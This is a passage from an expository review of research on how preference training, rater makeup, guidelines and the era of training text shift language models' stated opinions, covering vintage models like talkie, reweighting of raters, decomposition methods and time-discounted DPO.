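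Most of the added support came from answers that had been neutral. With SimPO on climate change, neutrality fell by 24 points and opposition by only 3. With DPO, neutrality fell by 10 points and opposition rose by 10. The preference data were the same in both cases, so the algorithm alone determined whether the model became more supportive or more opposed. A comparison of two rater pools therefore has to use the same algorithm for both.

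The team also trained models on the choices of Anthropic's early crowdworkers, the only human preferences in these tests. The models' positions on abortion stayed about the same under all three algorithms. If those workers leaned liberal, this had little effect here, probably because the answers they chose between seldom took different sides.

To test that reason, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. Training the smallest Llama-3 model with DPO to prefer supporting answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer opposing answers moved it only partway toward opposition, because the fine-tuned model had seldom given such answers. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO did not change it, though loosening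 PPO's penalty allowed somewhat larger shifts.

Raters can therefore change a model's positions through preference optimization if the answers differ in stance, the raters choose by stance, and the algorithm allows that change. In the artificial data, every choice favored the same stance. Real raters disagree, so the result also depends on how training handles a preference that only some of them share.

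### A preference that most raters share

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by planting a known bias in the votes of sixty simulated annotators. They took ordinary pairs of answers and added to each answer a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man and a Black or a White person. They programmed most of the annotators to favour women's names and Black-coded names, regardless of answer quality. Before preference optimization, the model signed with each kind of name about equally often.

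The table shows how often a small Qwen model used the favoured names. BA-DPO, the researchers' own version of DPO, adds an explicit term for annotator bias, so that training can attribute part of the annotators' votes to the name rather than to the answer's quality.

| Signature | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Black-coded name | 52% | 99% | 61% |

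DPO amplified the annotators' majority preference. A third of the annotators leaned against Black-coded names, and when two answers differed only in the name, the Black-coded one won about 67% of the votes (log-odds of 0.70). The tuned model nevertheless used such names 99% of the time, so its behaviour barely reflected the minority's votes. The increase from 67% to 99% corresponds to a *k* of about 7 in the sharpening formula from the overshoot test.

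Raters' opinions may work the same way, so replacing a few raters would change little unless the majority switched. But this is an extrapolation from planted names, which had nothing to do with an answer's quality and appeared in every answer, making them far easier to learn than a position on abortion.

Ferrara and colleagues could test only surface features with real people. They used a public collection of votes from 227 identified annotators. Much longer answers and answers with formatting, such as headings and lists, each won about 73% of the time. These equally strong preferences had very unequal effects on the small model after DPO. Its answers became a third longer, at 385 tokens against 289 (a token is a word or part of one), but the share with formatting rose by less than 4 points, which was within the noise.

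The researchers know of no such collection for a social attribute. Their experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to learn and exaggerate a shared taste, but not whether the politics of real raters had that effect on any released model.

Balancing the pool of raters doesn't remove a preference that every group shares. Ferrara and colleagues tried Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of annotators the model fits worst, but it undid only 4% to 18% of the shift in names. Similarly, if attitudes to working wives changed among both liberals and conservatives, a politically balanced pool would still reflect the attitudes of its year.

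### Why votes can't separate shared taste from quality

In the model behind BA-DPO, the chance that annotator *k* prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

σ(q₁ + θₖa₁ − q₂ − θₖa₂)

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *a* is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, θₖ is the annotator's bias towards the attribute, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Adding 1 to the quality of every answer with the attribute and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias leaves every predicted vote the same, because the two changes cancel.

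Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can determine the differences in bias between annotators, provided that the annotators are linked by having judged some of the same pairs. In data with planted biases, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or more. But more votes can't determine the average bias, just as a larger survey sample can't separate age, survey year and birth year. The developer therefore has to decide how much of a shared preference counts as quality.

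Raters within one collection differ in age and politics, so researchers can use votes from identified raters to see how those characteristics affect their choices. But the raters all work in the same year, and usually under the same guidelines. If they all prefer the answer "that is her decision to make", their votes fit three explanations equally well: the answer is better, the raters share an attitude of the time, or they all followed the same rule.

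### When the public writes the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues changed the principles instead of the raters. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution. They tuned one model with this public constitution and another with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. An AI judge supplied the feedback in both cases.

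The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model tuned on it showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other model. On Pew questions like those Santurkar and colleagues used, the two models reflected similar political ideologies.

This is a guideline effect under the definition used here, because the date and the judge stayed the same. It also shows that the makeup of a group can influence a model without the group rating any answers. The political effect was close to zero, but that may be specific to this constitution, because a rule that asks for impartial answers gives a judge no reason to favour either side on abortion. A constitution with rules about gender roles or immigration might have changed the model's answers considerably.

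Using the same judge for both constitutions may also have limited the effect, because the judge applied the same idea of impartiality to each. If two groups write similar general principles and one judge interprets them, we should expect similar politics.

### A political lean without political raters

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, using collections of facts and science questions. The models then scored left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. Left-leaning statements tended to score higher, and the gap was wider in larger models. The gap was strong on subjects such as climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on others, such as taxes.

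These models are old, but the reasoning behind the result still applies. Whether a statement about chemistry is true doesn't depend on the labeler's politics or the year, so a reward model can acquire a political lean from feedback that contains almost no opinions. The model may have learned from its training text that accurate statements and left-leaning ones often appear in similar contexts or use similar language. On climate, the lean could also arise partly because one side's statements agree better with the scientific findings.

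The base model also affects what a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. The Llama ones favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while the Gemma ones favoured words about closeness to other people. The difference remained when the researchers used the same preference data and training procedure for both.

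Subtracting a base model's answers from its tuned model's doesn't fully remove the base model's influence, then. The reward model that interprets the raters' choices starts from a base model too, and fills in whatever the choices leave open. Two developers with identical feedback could get different value shifts. Agency and closeness aren't positions on public issues, so how much of a political shift could arise in this way is unknown. (Whether the age of the text contributes is a matter for experiments that change the text.)

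### Writing style that brings opinions with it

Raters might also shift a model's opinions without expressing their own. Suppose they prefer calm, polite and carefully qualified answers about cooking, software and travel. In the base model's training text, people who write that way may hold different opinions from people who write bluntly. A model that learns the style may also learn the opinions that usually go with it.

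In an invented example, 70% of the carefully written training passages on working wives approve of them, as do 50% of the blunt ones. The base model writes carefully 30% of the time and so approves 56% of the time (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50). After tuning, it writes carefully 95% of the time, and approval rises to 69%. This is a value shift of 13 points, even though no rater saw a question about working wives.

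Several results suggest that training on one quality of an answer can change others. In the popular preference collections, the better and worse answers differ mostly in style, yet training on one of these collections raised support on climate change by as much as 27 points. When Ali and colleagues tuned models only on toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, compared with 0.083 when they tuned on emotional awareness itself. Ferrara and colleagues found that a strong correction for length made answers much shorter but raised the share with formatting to 70%, higher than under uncorrected DPO.

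Other results count against a simple style effect. In the comparison of rater groups, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings were less toxic than those tuned on men's, but no different in emotional awareness. General tuning changed several qualities at once, while the added effect of using one group's ratings was limited to the quality that group had rated. A style effect would also have to depend on the algorithm, since DPO hardly changed support on climate change with the same data that SimPO used.

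None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would require training a model on pairs of answers that cover neutral subjects and differ only in style, then asking it about public issues. If the model's positions changed, neither the raters' politics nor the date of their political attitudes could be the cause. The raters' taste in prose could still depend on their education or on the fashion of the year, so the explanation is an alternative to the usual accounts of raters' opinions more than to the population and period effects as defined here.

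### How large the effects could be

The makeup of the raters does affect tone. With the date and the definitions fixed, switching entirely from conservative to liberal raters changed the model's emotional awareness by about 5 points. Developers rarely make a complete switch. In the pool that Ali and colleagues recruited, liberals outnumbered conservatives by 35 percentage points. A complete switch changes that gap by 200 percentage points, from all conservative to all liberal, so if the effect were proportional, balancing the pool would change emotional awareness by less than 1 point.

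A model's answers probably don't shift in proportion to the makeup of its raters, since the signature experiment turned a two-to-one majority into near-unanimity. If the answers clearly take sides and raters choose by side, balancing that pool could move a model from near-certainty to indecision. The published experiments don't narrow the range of possible effects much for opinions on public issues, because none tuned models on the political choices of real liberal and conservative raters.

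Changing the guidelines has a range of effects at least as wide. The rewritten constitution left political leanings about where they were. The artificial pairs about immigration simulate raters who all obey a rule such as "prefer the answer that supports immigration", and they produced a shift of up to 53 points with DPO and none with PPO. An AI judge like the one Zhang and colleagues tested could plausibly obey such a rule almost completely, but human raters might comply less. No experiment here gave the same people two sets of instructions and tuned a model on each set of ratings.

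## Training experiments that change the era of the text

The published collections of human feedback span about five and a half years, and opinion on most questions moves only a few points in that time. Researchers can create a much longer gap with a *vintage model*, a base model they train from scratch only on text written before a chosen year. If the text ends in 1930 and the post-training takes place in 2026, the gap is almost a century. At most 28% of Americans approved of working wives in 1936, compared with 88% in 2025. Post-training that brought a vintage model fully up to date on this question would therefore move its answer by about 60 points, which even a rough audit could detect.

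### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930-13b, the model that Yakura and colleagues used in their experiment on people's picture of the past. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

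The same team trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so if they disagree about working wives, it is probably not because one of them failed to understand the question.

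The twins still differ in more than date. Old text has to be scanned, and the scanning software makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The writers also differ, because few people in 1930 could publish a book or a newspaper article, and most who could were presumably well educated, whereas almost anyone can post on the web. Text therefore has something like a population effect of its own, and a difference between the twins' opinions could come from who wrote the text as well as when.

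### How talkie became an assistant

Existing post-training data would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant behaves, so Levine and colleagues built their own in three steps.

The developers of talkie first fine-tuned the base model on pairs of instructions and answers. They made these pairs from entries in old reference books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. One of the etiquette manuals dates from 1859, so this step could even have made some of talkie's opinions older than those in the text its base model was trained on.

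The researchers then trained talkie with preference optimization. They generated prompts that asked it to summarise documents, answer direct questions or carry on a conversation, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers. On prompts held out from training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Since the same judge guided the training and gave the scores, part of the rise may reflect talkie learning that judge's preferences.

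In the last step, another Claude model, Opus 4.6, held long conversations with talkie. The researchers kept the better ones and fine-tuned talkie on them to reduce its remaining faults in conversation.

Levine and colleagues accept that learning from an AI judge "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their example is an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, which spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites, after this training. This is a change of style and doesn't show that the judge changed talkie's values, since a model can oppose married women's employment in a numbered list of reasons.

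The judge had only limited influence on talkie, because it rated how well talkie followed instructions and could choose only between answers that talkie had written. The conversations with Claude Opus might have had more influence, because Claude's questions and objections could lead talkie to make concessions that the base model rarely would.

### A model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern language out of post-training. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on English text written between 1700 and 1913. For post-training, they took answers from documents of the same period. A program discarded any answer that used words other than those in its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".

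The process still used modern models. An AI judge ranked candidate answers, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus wrote instructions to fit these answers, and people checked the results for later knowledge. For a larger collection of about 288,000 pairs, a version of the 1913 model wrote the instructions, but an AI judge again selected the pairs.

The rule about vocabulary controls words better than it controls values. Writers before 1913 argued for and against women's suffrage in much the same vocabulary. A judge that rated the arguments in favour as more coherent would pass more of them on to the model, even with only authentic period vocabulary in the text.

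Luo and colleagues tested for leakage, meaning information from after the cutoff, by comparing how well base and tuned versions could describe historical events. The table gives the share of events each model described correctly, by the more lenient of two standards.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 0.9% |
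| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger collection | 20.3% | 0.6% |

Talkie's recall of earlier events rose sixfold after post-training. Most of the rise probably came from learning to answer questions, since post-training is unlikely to have taught it much history. The same could be true of opinions: a base model may have learned a clear view of working wives from its text and still ramble when asked about it. Some of what looks like a value shift in a vintage model would then be a view from 1930 that the model could not state clearly before tuning.

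Knowledge of later events rose less, by a factor of three, from about three events for the base model to about nine for the tuned one. This gives no sign that Claude's help added many later facts, but the numbers are tiny and the comparison covers only facts, not opinions. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests could have missed social values from after 1913 that leaked into their model, because finding them requires drawing out particular answers and judging each one.

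### Moving a modern model into the past

Training a vintage model is expensive, so researchers have also tried to make modern models write in the style of an earlier period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model estimated the date of each continuation from its style. GPT-4o's prose still looked like twenty-first-century writing, even when it was given 20 examples from the period. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages brought the estimated dates of its continuations into line with those of the real books.

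Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 250 passages about subjects that people understood differently then, and tested it on passages it hadn't seen. Readers then tried to pick the authentic text out of four unlabelled answers. They chose the authentic text 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, and the two untuned models' answers 10% and 4%. Fine-tuning made the answers more convincing, but readers could often still tell them from the authentic text.

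Prompting for a period style works much better with newer models. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested models on 866 questions with authentic answers from 1831 to 1930. When prompted to answer in the style of a particular year, GPT-4o wrote in a style that was on average 79 years too recent. GPT-5.4's style was about two years too old, and GPT-6 Astra's was four years too recent. Fine-tuning on period text reduced GPT-4.1's error from 27.5 years to 2.9.

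A model can match the style of a year without reproducing the opinions people held then. The newer models tend to exaggerate the ways old prose departs from modern norms, for example by making female characters excessively pious. A modern model speaking as someone from 1884 might therefore give more traditional answers about women than people in 1884 would have given. A researcher who used it as a stand-in for people of that time would then overestimate how much values have changed since.

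*Chronologic* also includes talkie and its twin. Talkie's base version wrote in a style 30 years too recent on average, while the tuned version was 13 years off. Post-training with a modern judge thus made talkie's prose look older, because most questions specify a year well before 1930 and a tuned model is better at following instructions. We can't tell from this result how talkie writes when nobody specifies a year.

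A second test in the same work checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

| Model | Filling a gap in an old text | Longer answers in a stated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Talkie, tuned | 37.4% | 23.8% |
| Modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% |
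| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% |

Post-training reduced talkie's lead over the twin by about a tenth on both tasks. Fine-tuning a modern Qwen model on old text brought it almost level with talkie at filling gaps, but it remained far behind on the longer answers. On this evidence, later tuning only partly removes the effect of the era of a model's original training text. However, the scores depend heavily on style, so they are at best weak evidence about opinions.

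### Tuning a model towards a year

A modern base model is trained on text from many decades, so tuning might change the opinions it expresses by drawing on a different part of what it has already learned. An earlier experiment, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), found that this works for facts. It collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. The base model LLaMa2 had training data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched those of 2019.

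The researchers fine-tuned LLaMa2 on the correct answers for one target year. To steer the model towards that year without teaching it new facts, they picked 5,000 training questions that it already had some chance of getting right. The questions didn't mention a date. On new questions about other subjects, the model's score against the correct answers for 2022 rose by up to 62%. When they aimed for 2010 instead, the score against that year's answers was up to 2.8 times that of the untuned model.

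It is less clear whether training can shift a model's values in the same way. A question about who holds an office has one right answer in a given year, but writers in any year disagree about whether wives should work. To express the opinions of 1950, a model would have to learn how common each view was. Much of its training text about 1950 also comes from later writers, who often criticise the attitudes they describe. In the audits, naming a year in the prompt recovered only part of the real change in opinion, though fine-tuning might recover more.

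A researcher could test whether dated facts alone can make a model's opinions dated by tuning a modern base model only on factual answers from 2010 and then asking it about same-sex marriage. If support fell towards its 2010 level, the usual explanation based on raters would need revising. Developers want assistants to know who the current president is, and feedback that rewards current facts could make a model's opinions more recent even if no rater judged an opinion. This would still be a period effect, since later feedback contains later facts, but the raters' attitudes would not be the cause.

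Ordinary post-training may not shift models towards the present as strongly. Zhao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Tülu 2, a tuned version of Llama 2, and both still did relatively better on answers from earlier years.

### Four combinations of text and post-training

Vintage models make a new comparison possible. A researcher takes one base model trained on old text and one trained on modern text, and gives each of them both period and modern post-training. Here are invented results for approval of working wives:

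| Text of the base model | Period post-training | Modern post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1930 | 25% | 60% |
| Modern web | 65% | 90% |

Modern post-training raises approval by 35 points in the old model and by 25 in the modern one. The second increase is smaller because a model at 65% has less room to rise. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for this, the two increases are nearly equal (1.50 and 1.58). Pretraining on modern text adds 40 points with period post-training and 30 with modern post-training. In this example, pretraining text and post-training contribute similar amounts to how contemporary a model sounds.

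All four models are tuned, so the comparison avoids treating a base model's text predictions as opinions. Sharpening also can't explain the old model's rise from 25% to 60%, because that rise crosses 50%.

Models exist for all four combinations of old or modern text with period or modern tuning, but they are unrelated to one another. TypewriterLM has old text and mostly period post-training. GPT-1900 was trained on text from before 1900, and Luo and colleagues report that it learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model wrote freely. MonadGPT combines modern text with period tuning. Willison reports in *MonadGPT* that the model's makers fine-tuned an existing assistant on 11,000 texts from the early modern period. Ordinary commercial assistants have modern text and modern tuning. These models differ in size, language and skill, so comparing their opinions would reveal little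 about the effect of dates.

Talkie and its twin are a much better match, but only some of the models needed for the comparison are available. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b*, lists talkie as both a base model and a tuned model, but the twin only as a base model. The tuned talkie has had both period and modern training, so it can't represent either kind alone. To complete the design, someone would have to make two tuned versions of both talkie and its twin, one with talkie's post-training stopped after the reference books and one with fully modern post-training. This would take far less computation than training the base models did.

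Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage base models as judges, which would also allow preference optimization with period feedback. Without it, the period column would contain only fine-tuning, so the two columns would differ in method as well as era.

### Leakage and other differences

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with such models, and each applies here. A researcher must say what historical record the model is based on, check that no later material has entered any part of the finished system, fix the questions and prompts in advance, and state what the comparison model does and doesn't hold constant.

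The second requirement concerns leakage. Willison points to two sources of it in talkie, later text that slips into the training data and modern models that help with the tuning. The finished 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one of their own leaks to journals that the library catalogue had dated by their first issue. A model "from 1913" picked up information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from one such volume. Text that explains that law may well also convey the attitudes behind it.

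Leakage of later text into the old model's training data makes the model more modern than its label suggests. In the four-way comparison, this would usually make the effect of the text look smaller than it is. Modern help with the period post-training would do the same to the effect of the tuning. A small difference is therefore weaker evidence of a small effect than a large difference is of a large one.

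The questions also need careful wording. Talkie interpreted a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy as being about childbirth until Yakura and colleagues added the word "deliberately". The modern model, gpt-5.5, declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers forced it to choose. The two models then took opposite sides on 10 of 12 questions, which covered subjects such as married women's work, contraception and the death penalty. The paper describes its talkie model as instruction-tuned in one place and untuned in another, so the result can't be used as a measurement of either version.

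Talkie's answers also matched the majority in the oldest available polls on only five of eight Gallup questions. Those polls date from 1936 or later, and one of the mismatches, on abortion, involved questions that weren't strictly comparable. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that talkie's answers reflect average opinion in 1930.

The twin comes closer than gpt-5.5 to meeting the fourth requirement because it matches talkie in size and computation, but even this pair differs in more than date. Yakura and colleagues suggest a series of models with staggered cutoffs. If opinions changed steadily from one cutoff to the next while the kinds of sources stayed the same, the date would be a more convincing explanation than scanning errors or genre. Ranke-4B is one such series, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025)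 introduces a family of tuned models, each with its own cutoff. The second family was built for forecasting, but researchers could also ask it opinion questions.

Even a perfect pair of base models would leave the main question about post-training open. The judgments of a modern judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 reflect its own earlier raters, rules and training text. The 35 points in the invented example combine the effects of all three, and the design does not separate them.

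The total can still be informative. If all 35 points came from a 95-year gap in feedback dates, and opinion had changed evenly, feedback collected two years later would move a model by less than one point. This limit is only approximate, because attitudes change faster in some decades than in others, and rater or guideline effects in the opposite direction could offset part of a larger period effect. But if modern post-training barely changed talkie's opinions despite a gap of about a century, it would be hard to argue that a difference of two or three years explains a large gap between commercial models.

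## What existing feedback data can separate

Existing feedback can help separate the effects of the date, the raters and the rules if someone recorded who gave each judgment or when. With a single collection, a researcher can change how much each rater counts and retrain the model.

### Reweighting raters to match the public

Pollsters have much the same problem as developers, because the people who answer a survey seldom resemble the public. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) covers a telephone poll of 1,005 adults, of whom 50% were college graduates and only 14% were under 35. Gallup corrected for this by weighting the responses. Graduates received an average weight of 0.72 and adults under 35 an average of 1.74, which lowered graduates to 36% of the weighted sample and raised young adults to 25%.

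A researcher can weight raters in the same way:

weight = group's share of the public ÷ group's share of the rater pool

Suppose a pool is 70% liberal and 30% conservative, while the public is evenly split. When two answers disagree about working wives, liberals choose the approving one 80% of the time and conservatives 40%. Weighting each liberal's judgment by 0.71 and each conservative's by 1.67 matches the pool to the public and lowers approval in the feedback from 68% to 60%. The researcher then repeats preference optimization from the same fine-tuned model, multiplies each judgment's effect on training by its weight, and asks the old and new tuned models the same survey questions.

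If the base model gives 50% approval and the tuned models copy their raters, the value shift shrinks from 18 points to 10. The 8-point reduction is a population effect, because the date, guidelines, prompts and answers are the same in both runs. This effect does not explain the remaining 10 points.

A shift that doesn't shrink is harder to interpret. With the amount of sharpening assumed in the overshoot test (*k* = 10), feedback with 68% approval produces a model with over 99% approval, and feedback with 60% approval produces one with 98%. A change in the raters' politics that moves approval by eight points therefore barely changes the model's answers. Comparing the two models in log-odds reveals the difference, as does comparing them on questions where the weights change the majority.

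Weighting also makes a collection less informative, because a few people's judgments count for more. The usual formula for the effective number of judgments is

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

In the example, it gives 84% of the original number. Weighting Google's LaMDA raters by age would reduce the effective number further, to 72%, because the pool had so few people aged 55 or over that each would count 2.5 times. With less information, the model may change less during training, and the value shift could shrink for that reason alone. To check, the researcher can repeat the run with the same weights shuffled at random among the raters. Only a reduction beyond the one in the shuffled run is evidence about the raters' makeup.

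### People whom weights can't represent

Reweighting cannot represent conservatives over 65 if the pool contains none, because their weight would be their share of the public divided by zero. The researcher can merge them with younger conservatives, but that assumes both groups would judge answers alike. Having very few raters from a group is nearly as bad. If 2 raters out of 1,000 stand for 5% of the public, each counts 25 times, and the model learns that group's tastes from two people.

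Weights also can't correct for raters who differ from the rest of their group. Conservatives who sign up to rate chatbots may differ from other conservatives. Suppose 55% of conservatives in the pool approve of working wives, compared with 40% of all conservatives. Approval in the unweighted feedback is 72.5%. Weighting reduces it to 67.5%, but a representative pool would give 60%. Weighting has removed 5 of the 12.5 excess points, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the other 7.5 to the date or the guidelines.

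This probably happens in practice. The sample in *Chain of Alignment*, for instance, matched the public by party but had too few Protestants. Weighting by religion as well would help if the dataset includes it, though each added characteristic makes the groups smaller. If the raters answered ordinary survey questions, the researcher can compare conservatives in the pool with those in a national poll. A large difference would mean weighting by politics isn't enough.

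Few public collections contain the data needed for this analysis. PRISM does not include its participants' politics. Ali and colleagues recorded their raters' politics, but reweighting the ratings of tone would provide little evidence about positions on public issues.

### Splitting the change between two collections

Reweighting one collection can't reveal a period effect. With two collections from different dates, a researcher can use the Kitagawa decomposition, named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. It splits the difference between two averages into a part due to the mix of groups and a part due to changes within the groups. Here is an invented example:

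| | Earlier collection | Later collection |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' share of the pool | 70% | 50% |
| Conservatives' share of the pool | 30% | 50% |
| Approval among liberals | 80% | 78% |
| Approval among conservatives | 40% | 50% |
| Approval in the whole pool | 68% | 64% |

The composition part multiplies each group's change in share by its average approval over the two dates. Liberals contribute −0.20 × 79, or −15.8 points, and conservatives contribute +0.20 × 45, or +9.0, for a total of −6.8. The within-group part multiplies each group's average share by its change in approval. Liberals contribute 0.60 × −2, or −1.2 points, and conservatives contribute 0.40 × +10, or +4.0, for a total of +2.8. The two parts add up to the 4-point fall in approval.

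Total approval fell because the later pool had more conservatives, even though conservatives became more approving and liberals barely changed. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that raters had become less approving over time.

The +2.8 depends on averaging the two pools. The within-group change is +1.6 points with the earlier pool's 70/30 mix and +4 points with the later pool's 50/50 mix. Both are legitimate because a period effect is defined for a particular kind of pool, but a researcher should report which mix they used.

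The within-group part is a period effect only if the guidelines stayed the same and each group's members were similar at both dates. If the later guidelines told raters to avoid sexist answers, conservatives might choose the approving answer more often without having changed their minds. If the later conservatives were younger, the 10-point rise could be a difference between generations. Splitting the pool by age as well as politics would account for the age difference but not for a change in guidelines.

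The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 independent judgments from each group in each collection, the standard error on the +2.8-point estimate is about 1.4 points. The real uncertainty is larger because judgments by the same person aren't independent. Public opinion on most questions takes years to move by 2.8 points.

### Why the prompts and answers must match

In feedback data, "approval" means how often raters choose an approving answer over the alternative, so it depends on the alternative. In the earlier collection, raters might choose between "that is her decision to make" and "a wife belongs at home". By the later collection, the models may have stopped writing the second answer, so the alternative is now "couples should weigh it up together". The same liberals could choose the first answer 80% of the time in the earlier collection and 60% in the later one. A decomposition would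 show a 20-point fall in approval among liberals even though their views had not changed.

If some of the same pairs appear in both collections, the researcher can compare only those. Otherwise, a developer who is already collecting new feedback can add a few hundred old pairs to the new collection. Both groups of raters will then have judged the same pairs, so any difference in their judgments comes from the date, the raters or the guidelines. The decomposition can remove the part due to the mix of raters.

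A researcher can avoid the cost of new ratings by training one reward model on each collection, both from the same base model, and having them score one shared set of pairs. The reward models will still have learned from different examples, so one trained on a collection with no traditional answers has little basis for scoring such an answer.

### Using the date of each judgment

Some collections run for a long time, so a researcher can use the date of every judgment instead of comparing two batches. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe a training method that does this, called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). Ordinary DPO gives a judgment from three years ago the same influence as one from last week. NS-DPO multiplies each judgment's effect on training by

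γ^(T − t − 1)

where *t* is the period in which the rater made the judgment, *T* is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old judgments lose influence. With γ = 0.95, a judgment loses half its weight about every 14 periods. After 99 periods, less than 1% is left. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The researchers tested NS-DPO on a Llama 2 chat model with artificial drift over 100 periods. One test used survey questions about global issues and gradually shifted the preferences from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. On new questions, NS-DPO picked the answer that the final country preferred more than 60% of the time, while methods that ignored dates did so about 55% of the time. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference. In other tests, the researchers switched from one automatic judge to another partway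 through. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the judgments. Without drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

Discounting older judgments requires more data. The mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified kind of model, and it requires judgments from every period and a known limit on the total drift. For a given amount of drift, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many judgments, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

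NS-DPO can't identify the cause of drift, so it can't separate the date of feedback from the makeup of the raters. This may not matter to a developer who wants a model with current preferences. The simulated drift from the United States to Brazil was a change of population. Son and colleagues list changes in the audience among the causes of drift, along with new information and cultural trends. If students flood a site like compar:IA, NS-DPO will favour their votes just as it would favour a real change in French attitudes.

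An explicit time term has the same weakness. Suppose a researcher models the chance that a rater chooses the approving answer using only a constant and the date. Over two years the rater pool goes from 70% to 50% liberal, and nobody changes their mind. Approval falls from 68% to 60%, and the model attributes the whole 8-point drop to the date. If the researcher adds a term for the rater's politics, the effect of the date drops to zero. The researcher can't make this correction if nobody recorded the raters' politics.

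The researcher can also add a separate term for each rater, so that the date effect is estimated only from changes in each person's own choices over time. This removes the effect of changes in the pool, but over a few months, raters whose choices change are more likely to have become tired or more practised than to have changed their views on marriage. A term for each version of the guidelines works if some raters used the old version while others used the new one. If everybody switched on the same day, the effect of the new rules is hard to separate from that of the day's news, and the only hint that the rules were responsible is a sudden jump in the choices.

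### A regression across survey questions

Many developers release a tuned model without any of its feedback. Someone outside the company can still measure its value shift on many survey questions and look for a pattern. If late feedback caused the shifts, they should be largest where public opinion is moving fastest. If liberal raters caused them, the shifts should be largest where liberals differ most from the public. A regression estimates both at once:

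value shift = constant + *Y* × trend + *S* × group gap + error

The trend is in points per year and the group gap is in points, so *Y* is in years and *S* is a share of the pool. An estimate of *Y* = 10 and *S* = 0.3 would mean that the shifts look like ten years of change in public opinion plus a pool with 30% of its members from the group. Because *Y* is in years, it can be checked against the dates of the feedback. If the shifts are between two tuned models whose feedback was two years apart, a *Y* of 25 suggests that something other than the passage of time is affecting the estimate.

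The difficulty is that liberals tend to be furthest ahead on the questions that are moving fastest in their direction. When the trend and the group gap have a correlation of *r* across questions, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large as with no correlation, and the standard error is 2.3 times as large, so forty questions give about as much precision as eight uncorrelated ones. The correlation is about 0.8 for the five questions in the table of equivalent years. That figure is only a rough guide, because the leading group differs from row to row, but it suggests the problem is real.

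Adding more questions of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. It is better to find questions on which the public is moving away from the group. Suppose the group is 20 points above the public on two questions. Support rises by 1 point a year on the first and falls by 1 point a year on the second. Ten years of change predicts shifts of +10 and −10. A pool drawn half from the group predicts +10 on both. If the actual shifts are +10 and +4, the equations are

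*Y* + 20*S* = 10 and −*Y* + 20*S* = 4

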